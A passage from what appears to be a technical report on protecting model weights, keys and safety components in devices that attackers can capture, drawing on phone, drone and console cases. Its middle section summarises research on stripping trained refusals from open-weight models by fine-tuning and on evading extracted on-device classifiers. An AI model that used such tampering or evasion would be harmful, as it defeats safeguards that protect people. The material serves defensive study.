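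The survey's best evidence of misuse is that apps from different companies used the same model licence in 60 cases, with one licence used by 12 companies. An offline licence from the supplier Face++ cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year, so companies had a reason to share or copy one. But some of these companies may have been related, and a licence can be copied without extracting the model's weights.

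Physical protection of the phone, such as a secure element, can't keep many of these models secret, because their makers also publish them unencrypted in downloadable app packages or system images. Agyemang and colleagues got more than half of their items from system images.

Sun and colleagues tested only stored files for encryption, so their finding that a model is encrypted doesn't show that it would stay secret if an attacker captured the device.

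The results may not apply to language models. The largest model that Sun and colleagues recovered was 20 MB, and all the weight files in the Apple survey together are about a tenth the size of the 8-billion-parameter model in TZ-LLM. Wang and colleagues support their warning about language models on phones with an earlier study of mobile apps in general. A company that spends millions on a language model has more reason to encrypt it than the maker of a battery predictor, but protecting the larger model would also take more extra time and memory.

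App-store surveys also miss most cameras, robots and drones, because their software rarely appears in a store. Someone may have to take a captured drone apart to find out how it stores its models.

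## Safety components that run on the device

Some models in phones and apps are there to prevent harm. Other on-device safety components include block lists, refusals trained into language models, and limits on where or how fast a machine can move.

### Whom a component protects or restrains

Android phones have a shared service, SafetyCore, for classifying content. Google introduced it in November 2024, according to 9to5Google's *What's new in the November 2024 Google System Updates* (2024). Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* says that it classifies content only when an app requests it, and that neither the content nor the result goes to Google's servers. Google Messages uses it to find pictures and videos that may contain nudity. The app blurs them and warns users before they open, send or forward one, but lets them continue.

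Google leaves these warnings off by default for adults and turns them on for teenagers aged 13 to 17, and both groups can change the setting. Supervised children can't turn the warnings off, but a parent can control them through another app. An adult who has turned the warnings on wants them to work, so the adversary is whoever sends the unwanted pictures. A child who wants to avoid the warnings is also an adversary, and has physical access to the phone.

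The UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* announced a planned law to block nude images on children's devices in September 2026, after talks with Apple and Google that began in June. The Straits Times' *Britain to make Apple, Google block nude images on kids' devices* (2026) reports that the law would require the companies to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing such images, and would exempt adults who have passed an age check. This goes further than the companies' present features, which examine a picture only after someone has taken it. The privacy group Big Brother Watch criticised the plan as digital ID checks and surveillance software. In November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026) still described the law as in preparation. A phone under such a law would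 have to enforce the block against the child holding it. It would also have to protect its record of the user's age, because changing that record would lift the block.

Other components also differ in whom they act against:

| Component | What it does | Effect on the holder | Likely adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam classifier | Warns of probable fraud in a call or message | Protects | The scammer |
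| Block list of fraudulent websites | Stops the browser from opening them | Protects | The websites' operators |
| Block list of illegal images | Finds known images on the device | Restrains | The holder |
| Trained refusal | Makes a language model decline harmful requests | Mostly restrains | The holder |
| No-fly zone or speed limit | Stops a drone or vehicle from exceeding it | Restrains | The holder or a thief |

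Apple announced a plan in 2021 for iPhones to look for child sexual abuse material but later dropped it, according to PhoneArena's *Proposal would force Apple and Google to block explicit images*. Operating limits can work for or against the device's holder. Landing a drone before its battery runs out protects the owner's property, while a no-fly zone around an airport restricts the pilot to protect other people.

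### Integrity and secrecy

When the user wants a safety component to work, the component only has to be genuine and unaltered. Its maker signs it, the device checks the signature with a public key, and secure boot verifies the software that performs this check, all without requiring a secret in the device. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) describes Verified Boot, Android's version of secure boot, as meant to ensure that all code comes from a trusted source.

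The checks have to cover the component's model and settings as well as its program. In the Apple survey, the researchers saw no such check on a model's weights when a program loaded the model. The device also needs a protected record of the oldest version it may accept, because an outdated component with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

When a safety component restricts the person holding the device, the same checks must work even though that person controls the hardware. The holder may be able to disturb the processor during a signature check, as one contestant did with the RP2350, or install a different operating system if the maker allows it. Encrypting a drone's map of no-fly zones wouldn't stop the pilot from replacing the software that enforces them.

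The best argument for keeping a detector secret is that it is easier to evade once attackers can study a copy. With its weights, they can calculate which changes to an input would lower the detector's score. In 2025 researchers recovered SafetyCore's classifier from a phone and could then defeat it. When millions of phones use the same detector, extracting it from one phone also exposes it for all of them.

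Anyone can buy a phone that contains the detector, query it without limit, and train a functional copy from its outputs, even without access to the weights. A maker should therefore design a fleet-wide detector as if the weights were already public. The maker can replace the detector often and combine it with user reports or server-side checks.

Secrecy can still delay attackers. Suppose they need three weeks to extract and study a detector. If its maker replaces it every four weeks, attackers can exploit what they learned for one week in four. With yearly replacement, they have 49 weeks. Inputs that fool one version may also fool the next, so the real benefit is probably smaller. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking what a detector looks for, which matters more when it acts against the phone's owner. For a detector on millions of phones, it makes sense to treat secrecy as a short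 delay and to avoid building anything that depends on it.

### Proving that a component ran

A remote service can refuse to deal with a device that doesn't prove its safety component ran. Suppose a messaging service accepts pictures only from phones that have checked them. SafetyCore doesn't report its results in this way, but a phone could do so through attestation:

1. The service sends the phone a fresh random number.
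2. The phone's protected hardware retrieves the hashes of the start-up software, which it recorded when the phone was switched on.
3. The classifier examines the picture in a protected part of the phone and produces a result.
4. The hardware combines the random number, the start-up hashes, the classifier's hash, the picture's hash and the result in one statement, and signs it with the attestation key.
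5. The phone sends the picture and the statement, with a certificate in which the maker confirms that the key belongs to genuine hardware.
6. The service checks the signature, looks for the certificate on a list of revoked ones, and compares the hashes and the random number with those it expects.

The random number prevents the phone's holder from reusing an old statement, and the picture's hash prevents them from attaching the statement to a different picture. An attestation that covered only the installed software would show that the phone had a genuine classifier, but not that the classifier had examined this picture. The stronger proof somewhat reduces privacy, because the service learns the result. It also covers only what happened inside the hardware, so a drone could prove that its no-fly software ran, but not that the position it received was correct.

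An attacker who has extracted the attestation key can skip the second and third steps. The attacker writes hashes and a result that the service will accept, adds the random number and signs the statement on an ordinary computer. Every check in the last step succeeds, although no classifier ran. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues used an extracted key to forge attestations for servers.

If an attestation key leaks, the maker can revoke its certificate so that services reject statements signed with it. If each device has its own key, this cuts off only the device that leaked. Android's compatibility rules have let makers put the same key in as many as 100,000 phones so that it doesn't identify an individual owner. Revoking a shared key also cuts off all the honest owners whose phones use it. Newer Android phones instead get short-lived certificates from a server. Once the server stops renewing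 a stolen key's certificate, the key is useful only until that certificate expires.

A key that signs for thousands of accounts attracts attention, but if someone forges statements only for their own phone, the maker may never learn that it should revoke the key. Revocation also takes effect only when a service checks the certificate, so a drone that can fly without contacting a service will still take off after its certificate has been revoked.

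### Google's transparency logs

Google says public transparency logs verify its claims about SafetyCore. A transparency log is a list that its operator can add to but can't alter without leaving evidence. For each release of an app, Google records a hash of the package file, the type of hash, and the package's name and version number.

The log is a tree of hashes, in which each parent is the hash of its children. For four entries A, B, C and D, the hash at the top is

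top = H( H(H(A) ‖ H(B)) ‖ H(H(C) ‖ H(D)) )

Google signs and publishes the top hash. To prove that C is in the log, it only has to supply H(D) and the combined hash of A and B. A user hashes C, combines the result with these two values and checks that the answer matches the published top hash. In a log with a million entries, the user would need about 20 hashes. Google calls this an inclusion proof. A second kind, the consistency proof, shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in the older one.

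In December 2025 Google added a test package to the log by mistake, and the entry is still there. Google's *Errata* (2025) presents it as evidence that nobody can rewrite the log, but one entry that Google chose to leave in place is weak evidence. Outsiders could detect a deletion by saving old top hashes and requesting consistency proofs.

Outsiders also need to compare the top hashes they receive, or Google could show different logs to different people. In *Binaries Under Doormats*, davek, who writes as part of Google's team, calls the log "independently witnessed", but Google's instructions for checking packages describe a public network of witnesses only as a plan.

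A log entry shows that Google recorded a particular package. If a thief stole Google's signing key and signed an altered package, the package would have a valid signature but no log entry. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent". In it, Google promises an entry for every production Android app it releases after 1 May 2026. According to davek, the logs would also expose an altered update that a court secretly ordered Google to send to one person. The update would either be missing from the log or be publicly visible in it, though someone would have to check the log to notice.

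By November 2026 Google had closed the log's original 2024 section and an April 2026 section to new entries, but people can still use both to check older versions.

The four items in an entry don't describe what the package does, so outsiders can't use them to confirm that SafetyCore keeps its results on the phone or that its classifier looks only for nudity. Outsiders can check the messaging app Signal more thoroughly, according to davek, because they can rebuild its Android app from the public source code and compare the result with the released version. Google's logs cover the whole package file, but not a model that an app downloads separately.

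To check a package, the user copies it from the phone to a computer and runs Google's verification program. If an attacker has altered the phone's operating system, the phone could supply a clean copy of the package while running a different one. The logs therefore work best for a willing user whose phone also has verified start-up software. They don't stop the phone's holder from changing its software.

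### Refusals in a model's weights

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making weapons. This behavior is stored in the weights, so retraining them can remove it. Checking a signature protects the model on the phone, but an attacker who has copied the weights can retrain them on another computer. Secrecy therefore matters more for refusals than for no-fly zones, unless the model is already public.

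*INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence, notes that a company can filter requests to a model on its own server, limit their number, monitor use and withdraw access, whereas someone who has the weights can work on them offline indefinitely. A separate guard model that screens questions and answers is still useful on the phone, but *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out that it can't prevent anyone from changing the main model's weights.

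*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test of trained refusals. The researchers tested 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models had up to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on phones, and five had extra defences against tampering. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each model and scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where a higher score means fuller and more convincing compliance. They excluded tampering that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%.

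Every model's score rose above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. One defended model, which used a method called TAR, had a worst score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But it scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test even before tampering, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a weakened attack. With tuned settings, one defence, Booster, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 in one model but only to 0.41 in another. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, scores stayed at 0.82 or higher. Such defences might stop a careless or poorly equipped user, but not someone who has made the effort to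 extract weights from a captured device.

Developers of defences often report that their models resist thousands of training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Independent tests have given much lower figures. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review that put the best result at several hundred steps, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that attackers have consistently undone the leading methods within dozens of steps.

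A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker who removes its refusals gains less. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training, has mostly hidden the knowledge instead. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. Even if unlearning worked, a user could supply the missing information in a prompt.

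*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead describes filtering text about dangerous biology out of the data before training. The resulting models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, far more than other defences had.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation for that result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They proved that the amount of information left in a model can't by itself guarantee slow relearning, because two models that give identical answers can respond differently to further training. They also constructed a simple model that held no information about a task but learned it in one step.

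The researchers then retrained the *Deep Ignorance* models on questions about hazardous biology for 293 steps. The filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on those questions and the unfiltered one 68.9%. When the researchers rewrote the filtered model's weights before retraining, in a form that gave the same answers, it reached 69.3%. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to retraining on its own.

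Their results on new questions are less decisive. The filtered model scored 45.3% in its original form and 54.0% in the rewritten form, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered model. The gap shrank from about 15 points to 6, but each figure is an average of only three runs, which varied by several points. The test also ran for far fewer steps than the 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*. It casts doubt on how much protection filtering gives, but doesn't show that it gives none.

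*Fool's Gold* (2026) assumes attackers will remove the model's refusals, and changes what the model answers afterwards. Other researchers are looking for safety limits they can prove mathematically, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says nobody has yet demonstrated these on the largest models.

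## Reports of captured and dismantled devices

Tests of trained refusals start with weights that anyone can download, but an attacker who wants to copy or alter a private model first has to get it out of a device. There are many reports of attempts to do this from the war in Ukraine, where both armies take apart each other's drones.

### The Molniya drones

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. On 24 August The New York Times reported that the drone had chosen its final target without a human operator. Its sources were Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the investigators who examined the wreckage. Other outlets repeated the story, including Semafor, in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), and The Insider, but they relied on the Times and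 add no independent evidence.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in the drones. Ukrainian officials said the module in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted. They could view its stored terrain images, which the drone could use to stay on course. They also examined its code, which they said showed what kinds of targets the drone could recognise and attack.

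Accounts differ on how many modules the investigators read. Meduza mentions one, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that modules from the attack and from intact test drones all lacked encryption. Storage was more likely to survive in the drones that failed to explode. The newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

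| Claim | Basis | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The drones contained Jetson Orin modules | Wreckage of two drones, which reporters photographed | Ukrainian officials, the reporters and Nvidia |
| The storage held terrain images and code naming types of target | Investigators read it | Ukrainian officials |
| The drone flew without an operator | It had no antennas and sent no radio signals | Ukrainian officials, by inference |
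| It was aiming for propane tanks | Its course and the targets in its code | Ukrainian officials, by inference |

A missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone selects its own targets, because the drone could be flying to programmed coordinates. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) makes this point but adds that a drone flying that way would have no use for a Jetson. It treats the readable code as proof of what the computer was doing. This goes slightly too far, because a list of the object types the software could recognise doesn't establish what it selected on 6 July. That would take a record of the flight.

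None of these accounts mentions anyone copying the recognition model's weights, but if the storage was unencrypted, the investigators could have copied them as easily as the images. Knowing the target types is useful in itself. Zaporizhzhia's defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, although Tom's Hardware doesn't say whether they got the idea from the recovered code.

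The investigators apparently did not face secure boot or disk encryption, which work on a Jetson only if the product's builder sets them up. The Molniya case therefore provides no evidence about how well these features would protect a captured device.

Earlier finds revealed less. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence identified a Jetson Orin in a new version of the Shahed attack drone, as Khrystoforov (2025) reported in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*. The agency also found one in the V2U, another attack drone, which it said "likely" compared its camera's view with stored terrain images, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, inferred the V2U's autonomy partly from its behaviour in battle.

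Lenta.ru's *В Минобороны Украины описали новую разработку России словами «противник прогрессирует»* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, found an AI module between a Molniya drone's camera and its radio modem but said he did not yet know its purpose. By July he was describing a Molniya with no control antenna, according to TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*.

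### Encryption and self-destruction in other drones

Some Russian drones are better protected. *Технології війни під мікроскопом*, a report by Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service (Радіо Свобода), describes a Ukrainian navy workshop that examines captured aircraft. A specialist there says that attack drones such as the Molniya are relatively quick to examine because the workshop gets so many of them, while reconnaissance drones are harder. To reach encrypted data, the team has to take the circuit board apart, find the right contacts and sometimes guess a password. The Orlan, a reconnaissance drone, took longest. The specialist doesn't say how often the team fails, but a guessable password suggests that the builders sometimes used encryption poorly.

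In May 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reported that Russian forces had taken apart a Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses, without obtaining the software that makes it effective. It did not explain what stopped them from getting it. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reported that Russian volunteers wrote a 100-page study of a downed Hornet and identified Qualcomm processors among its parts.

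In July, Newsbash's *Когда посмотрели* (2026) quoted a Russian air-defence expert who said specialists had forced down an undamaged Hornet and read its targeting software. He claimed the software allowed attacks on ambulances and buses when the battery ran low. That claim has obvious propaganda value, and Newsbash offers no code or images to support it. Both reports could be partly true, because the aircraft in the July report may be a different, better-preserved one, but neither shows whether the Hornet's protection worked.

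Russian sources also describe reading flight plans from captured drones. Комсомольская правда's *Рой птичек привёл к своему создателю*, which repeats a state television report, describes 13 AI-equipped drones seized from a car park near Rostov before launch. Technicians opened them in a shielded room to keep them from transmitting their location, connected a memory module to a chip programmer, and reportedly found a route to a military airfield. Life.ru's *Разведчики ВС РФ модернизируют трофейную технику украинской армии* quotes a Russian battalion commander who says his laboratory breaks into drones' programs and reads their routes. Neither claim has independent confirmation, and neither source says whether the data was encrypted.

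Some builders try to destroy the electronics. *Russia Booby-Traps Starlink Terminals on Drones to Block Ukrainian Intel Access* (Khomenko) describes a Molniya with a separate explosive charge meant to destroy its satellite terminal if the main warhead failed. Ukrainian engineers recovered the terminal intact. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that the Hornet also has a programmable self-destruction mode, but doesn't say whether it erases data or only destroys the aircraft.

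Ukrainian builders may have used malware for a similar purpose. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* reports that some captured drones carried code that could burn out a USB port and interfere with attempts to reuse them. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* notes that the claim rests on a video that appears to come from Russian sources.

A captor who wants only the aircraft can avoid these traps by replacing its computer. *Ценный «Чернозем»* (Волков and Горбунов, 2026), a November article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, describes a module that replaces a captured drone's control unit in a few minutes without any reprogramming. Encryption could still protect the old unit's contents, but it wouldn't stop the captor from reusing the motors, battery and frame.

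### A surveillance aircraft and a stealth drone

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on Hainan island. The crew had less than half an hour in the air and a few minutes on the ground to destroy what equipment they could. They used an axe on some of it and poured coffee into other equipment.

The main source on what the crew left behind is a damage assessment that the US Navy and the National Security Agency wrote that July. It is an official document, but it became public through The Intercept, which published it in 2017 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The assessment found that the crew had too little training in emergency destruction and left classified material aboard, including cryptographic keys. The Navy could replace the keys once it knew they were lost, but it couldn't undo the exposure of which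 signals the equipment collected and how. A drone has no crew to destroy anything, so its builder has to make erasure automatic.

In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost undamaged RQ-170, an American stealth drone. American officials confirmed losing one and asked for it back. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had sent the drone false satellite-navigation signals to make it land in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and neither government published flight data that would show which account is correct.

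In 2012 an Iranian general said his specialists had decoded the drone's data, and recited parts of its maintenance history as proof. The next year Iranian television showed aerial footage that it said came from the drone. Iran may have read some stored video, but the footage doesn't show that anyone broke strong encryption, because outsiders don't know whether the video was encrypted. There is better evidence that Iran copied the airframe's shape, which requires no keys. It built drones of the same shape, and Israel shot one down in 2018 and recovered the wreckage.

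### How the HDCP master key came out

Consumer products provide a longer record than captured weapons, and outsiders can often check a claim by buying the same product. Intel's HDCP encrypts video between a player and a screen. Its first version depended on a fleet-wide secret, and each device revealed a little of it, though none contained it in full.

The secret was a table M of 40 rows and 40 columns, in which the number in row i and column j equalled the number in row j and column i. Each device had a public list v of 40 zeros and ones, with 20 of each, and a secret list of 40 numbers:

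u = Mv

When two devices connected, they exchanged public lists. Each added up the numbers in its own secret list at the positions where the other's public list had a 1. The table was symmetric, so both got the same sum, which they used as a shared key.

A miniature version has a table with rows (3, 5) and (5, 2). The player's public list, (1, 0), selects the first row as its secret list, and the screen's public list, (0, 1), selects the second. Each device then uses the other's public list to pick a number from its own secret list. The player picks its second number and the screen picks its first, so both get 5. Someone who extracts both secret lists has the whole table.

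In 2001 Crosby, Goldberg, Johnson, Song and Wagner showed that an attacker who extracted the keys of about 40 devices could use linear algebra to break HDCP, Intel's copy protection system for digital video connections. In September 2010 someone anonymously published an HDCP master key, and Intel confirmed that it worked. The publisher never explained its origin, so it may have been computed from extracted device keys or leaked.

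HDCP included a list for blocking compromised devices, but anyone with the master key could make valid keys for any number of new devices. In 2011 Lomb and Güneysu used the master key to decrypt protected video with a circuit board that cost about €200. Every product that used only the first version remained exposed, no matter how well its chip protected its keys. Later versions of HDCP use public-key certificates instead of the shared table.

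### Game consoles

A console's owner has the hardware, plenty of time and a motive, because breaking the protection may let him play copied games. Sony's PlayStation 3 resisted for about four years. Then, in December 2010, a group called fail0verflow announced that Sony had used the same nonce for every ECDSA signature on its software. Two such signatures, s₁ and s₂, on messages with hashes h₁ and h₂, reveal the nonce:

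k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂) mod N

The private key can be computed from the nonce, so anyone could sign software that existing consoles accepted. Sony kept that key at its own premises and never put it in a console, so better protection of the console's chip would not have helped.

Microsoft's Xbox One, released in November 2013, lasted much longer. Tony Chen, one of its security designers, explained in a 2019 talk that Microsoft treated everything outside the main chip as untrusted, including the memory and hard disk. A security processor inside the chip held the keys. Microsoft also let owners switch an ordinary console into developer mode and run their own programs, so hobbyists had less reason to break it.

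In 2024 a software exploit gave users control of the part of the Xbox One's system that runs apps, but not the part that runs games. In March 2026 the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss on the original 2013 model. It uses two precisely timed voltage faults to take control of the start-up code, which Microsoft can't correct with an update because it is fixed in the chip.

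The Xbox One resisted a full public break for more than 12 years, until well after Microsoft stopped making it in 2020. That was long enough for a games company, but it would not be for a maker whose model weights must stay secret for 20 years. Someone may also have broken the console earlier and kept it private.

### Locked phones

The owner's passcode can help protect the data on a seized phone. According to *Особенности криминалистического анализа некоторых смартфонов на базе чипсетов Qualcomm* (Чиликов and Хоруженко, 2019), slides from a company that sells forensic software, investigators could copy the encrypted storage of phones running Android 4.4 or earlier and try passcodes on another computer. From Android 5, the encryption key also depended on a secret held by the phone's hardware, so investigators had to run each guess on the phone or extract that secret.

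Passcode strength then becomes important. Apple sets the calculation for each guess to take about 80 milliseconds. If an attacker bypassed the limit on wrong guesses, trying all million six-digit codes would take about 22 hours. Six characters chosen from lower-case letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion combinations, and trying them all would take five and a half years.

The best public evidence on which phones forensic tools can open comes from leaked tables of supported devices. Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells such tools to police. Its tables from April 2024, which 404 Media published that July, listed locked iPhones running iOS 17.4 or later as still under research, while many older combinations of phone and software were supported. Cellebrite uses these documents to tell customers what to expect, so it has a reason to make them accurate. But they become outdated within months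 as phone makers and forensic companies change their software.

Another leak, in October 2025, included Cellebrite's claim that it could extract data from Google's Pixel 6 to Pixel 9 phones running Google's own software, even if nobody had unlocked the phone since it started. Most of the user's files remain encrypted in that state, and Cellebrite said it couldn't guess the passcodes by trying them all. It could not get into the same models running an up-to-date version of GrapheneOS, a security-focused variant of Android. The phones had the same chips, so the difference came from the software.

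Most successful extractions depend on the phone having been unlocked since it last started, because the keys are then in memory. Apple therefore made iPhones restart after about three days without being unlocked, starting with iOS 18, and Google added a similar feature to Android in 2025. A restart removes those keys from memory, so police then have as much difficulty extracting data as they would if they had seized the phone switched off.

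Whether investigators can open a particular phone can change quickly. After a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, the FBI's existing tools failed on the gunman's new Samsung phone. Bloomberg reported that Cellebrite then supplied unreleased software, which opened it in 40 minutes. In early 2026 the FBI told a court that it had been unable to extract data from a Washington Post reporter's iPhone because it was in Lockdown Mode, a setting that disables many features attackers use. The filing is one of the few official records of a phone resisting extraction, though it covers only the period before it was written.

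Newly discovered chip flaws can also give attackers a way into older devices. Kaspersky (2026) reported a flaw in the start-up code of several Qualcomm chips and warned that attackers might reach any data stored on an affected device. If a phone's encryption depends on a strong passcode, controlling the start-up code would not directly reveal that passcode.

### A test of two DJI drones

In May 2026 the Chinese manufacturer DJI published an assessment of two of its drones, the Air 3S and the larger Matrice 4E. The American company OnDefend tested them between October 2025 and mid-March 2026, according to Digital Camera World's *The US never conducted its promised security review of DJI*. OnDefend bought the Air 3S from a shop without telling DJI and took the Matrice from a dealer's existing stock, which made it harder for DJI to supply specially prepared aircraft.

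The testers analysed the drones' signals for unauthorised data transfers and tried to intercept their connections and break the restrictions in their apps. They also took the drones apart and analysed each component. They found no critical, high or medium risks, and could not hack or tamper with either drone. Their 10 low-risk findings included weak encryption settings in an app and login tokens in web addresses.

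The audit is better evidence than DJI's word alone, but DJI commissioned it while fighting an American ban. DJI says the ban will cost it $1.56 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Independent cyber audit finds zero malware or backdoors in DJI drones*. The company might not have published a damaging result.

OnDefend also tested mainly for hidden access and data sent to China, because those were American officials' concerns. The published descriptions of the test mention no fault injection, side-channel measurements or imaging of memory cells. Five months of work by one team shows that these drones had no easy weakness in the areas tested, but a laboratory with a captured Matrice and no deadline might still be able to extract its keys.

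Earlier DJI models had more serious flaws. In 2023 Schiller and colleagues reported 16 vulnerabilities in several DJI drones, including some that let an attacker run code on the drone. DJI fixed the flaws before publication. The newer result may mean that DJI's security has improved, although the two teams tested different models by different methods.

### Cases that never become public

Failed attacks on captured devices rarely become public, just like failed attacks on security chips. Suppose armies and police forces capture 1,000 protected devices and defeat the protection on 100. If half of those 100 successful attacks become public, but only 5% of the 900 failed attacks do, the public record contains 50 successful attacks and 45 failed ones. A reader would conclude that the protection fails more than half the time, when it actually fails 10% of the time.

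Secrecy can bias the count in the opposite direction. An intelligence service that has learned to read an enemy's drones has reason to keep that secret so that the enemy keeps using them. If only 1% of the failures in the same example became public, the record would show one failure and 45 successes, a failure rate of about 2%. Shumlianskyi says he left out anything about the Hornet that might help Russia, and a Russian writer has the same reason to keep quiet about Russian equipment.

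Police also protect their methods. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into an iPhone 5c that had belonged to one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California, and refused to say who had supplied it. Five years later, the Washington Post identified the supplier as the Australian company Azimuth Security. The phone had no Secure Enclave, so the case is weak evidence about the security of newer iPhones.

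Successful self-destruction is especially hard to count. Ukrainian engineers could photograph the Molniya's satellite terminal because the charge had not destroyed it. If the charge had worked, they might have found only fragments and been unable to tell whether the drone had carried a terminal.

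## Designs that leave less to extract

The public record doesn't show how often protection fails on captured devices, so a cautious builder has to assume it sometimes will. The builder can try to reduce what an attacker gains from a successful extraction. An attacker has to get hold of a device, pay skilled people and buy or rent instruments. If the secrets are worth less than this costs, an attacker who wants money has no reason to start.

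### The cost test

Let F be the cost of developing an attack and c the cost of carrying it out on one device, including the device itself. Let V be what a fleet-wide secret is worth to the attacker, and v what a secret unique to one device is worth. An attacker needs to extract a fleet-wide secret only once, so extraction pays if

V > F + c

If every device has its own secret, attacking n devices costs F + nc and yields nv. Dividing by n gives the condition

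v > c + F/n

The table uses invented figures: F is $200,000, c is $5,000, V is $5 million and v is $500.

| Secret | Devices attacked | Cost | Value obtained | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet-wide | 1 | $205,000 | $5,000,000 | $4,795,000 profit |
| Unique | 1 | $205,000 | $500 | $204,500 loss |
| Unique | 10 | $250,000 | $5,000 | $245,000 loss |
| Unique | 1,000 | $5,200,000 | $500,000 | $4,700,000 loss |

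With the fleet-wide secret, the attack is worth trying even if it will probably fail, because the expected payoff exceeds the $205,000 cost once the chance of success is above about 4%. With unique secrets, the attacker loses another $4,500 on every device attacked.

That result depends on c staying above v. If a better method cut c to $100, the attacker would net $400 per device and recover the $200,000 after 500 devices. EUCLEAK needed only five minutes of measurements per key, so a low c is realistic for some chips, although the attacker still has to obtain each device.

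F and c roughly match the two scores that certification laboratories give an attack, one for finding it and one for repeating it. Under ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft rulebook from the EU's cybersecurity agency, an attack that reveals a master key common to all the devices normally gets no points for repetition, because the instructions passed to the next attacker already contain the key. This scoring assumes that attackers share their methods in full, though ENISA acknowledges that rival criminal groups may not, in which case F applies to each group separately.

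The test works best for thieves who want a profit. An intelligence service that wants the contents of one particular phone may spend far more to get them than any buyer would pay. The victim's loss can also be much larger than the thief's gain, so a maker may want to protect a secret that isn't worth stealing for money.

### From one shared key to many

Siemens's SIMATIC S7-1200 and S7-1500 controllers, which run factory machinery, shared a private key across each product family. According to *Siemens SIMATIC S7-1200 and S7-1500 CPU Families*, an advisory from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, an attacker could discover this key by working offline on a single unit, then use it to read confidential settings in projects it protected or attack older connections between controllers and operators' screens.

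SecurityWeek reports that the security company Claroty obtained the key through a software flaw that gave it direct access to the controller's memory, so it didn't have to attack the chip physically. Siemens responded by adding TLS 1.3, a standard protocol for encrypted connections, and a separate password for each device. Siemens knew of no misuse but thought it was becoming more likely.

Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* describes the same problem in robots, with a single AES key built into every Unitree G1 humanoid and other Unitree models. Anyone with the key and within Bluetooth range could take control of a robot through its Wi-Fi set-up process.

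A maker can give each device its own key by picking a random one and keeping a list, or by calculating it from a master key and the device's serial number. Calculating the keys saves storage, but the master key must never be in a device, because anyone who extracted it could calculate every other device's key. The safest arrangement is for the chip to generate its own key pair and export only the public half, so the factory has no list of secrets to lose.

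This approach requires keeping records, and the server that keeps them becomes a target. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* describes a case from 2026 in which Unitree's cloud service did not check whether an account owned the robot whose AES key it requested. An attacker could therefore get the key of someone else's robot without touching it, so c was close to zero. Unitree added the check in July, though owners could still obtain their own robot's key in late August.

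### Why unique keys don't save the weights

Every device has to decrypt its copy of a model to the same weights, so giving each device its own key doesn't reduce what an attacker gets by extracting the weights from one device. If the maker encrypted a 7.9 GB model separately for each of a million devices, it would have to prepare and send 7.9 million gigabytes of ciphertext, and an attacker would still need to break only one device.

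The weights are therefore a fleet-wide secret, whatever keys the devices use. If a competitor would pay $5 million for the model, the first row of the table applies and the attacker makes a profit of $4,795,000. The relevant F and c are those of the least protected product that runs the model.

To make extraction unprofitable, the maker has to either raise F and c on every product that runs the model or reduce the value of the weights. The methods for protecting keys in the next few sections can still delay an attacker who wants the weights, because the stored weights are unreadable without a key.

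### Public keys and one-way encryption

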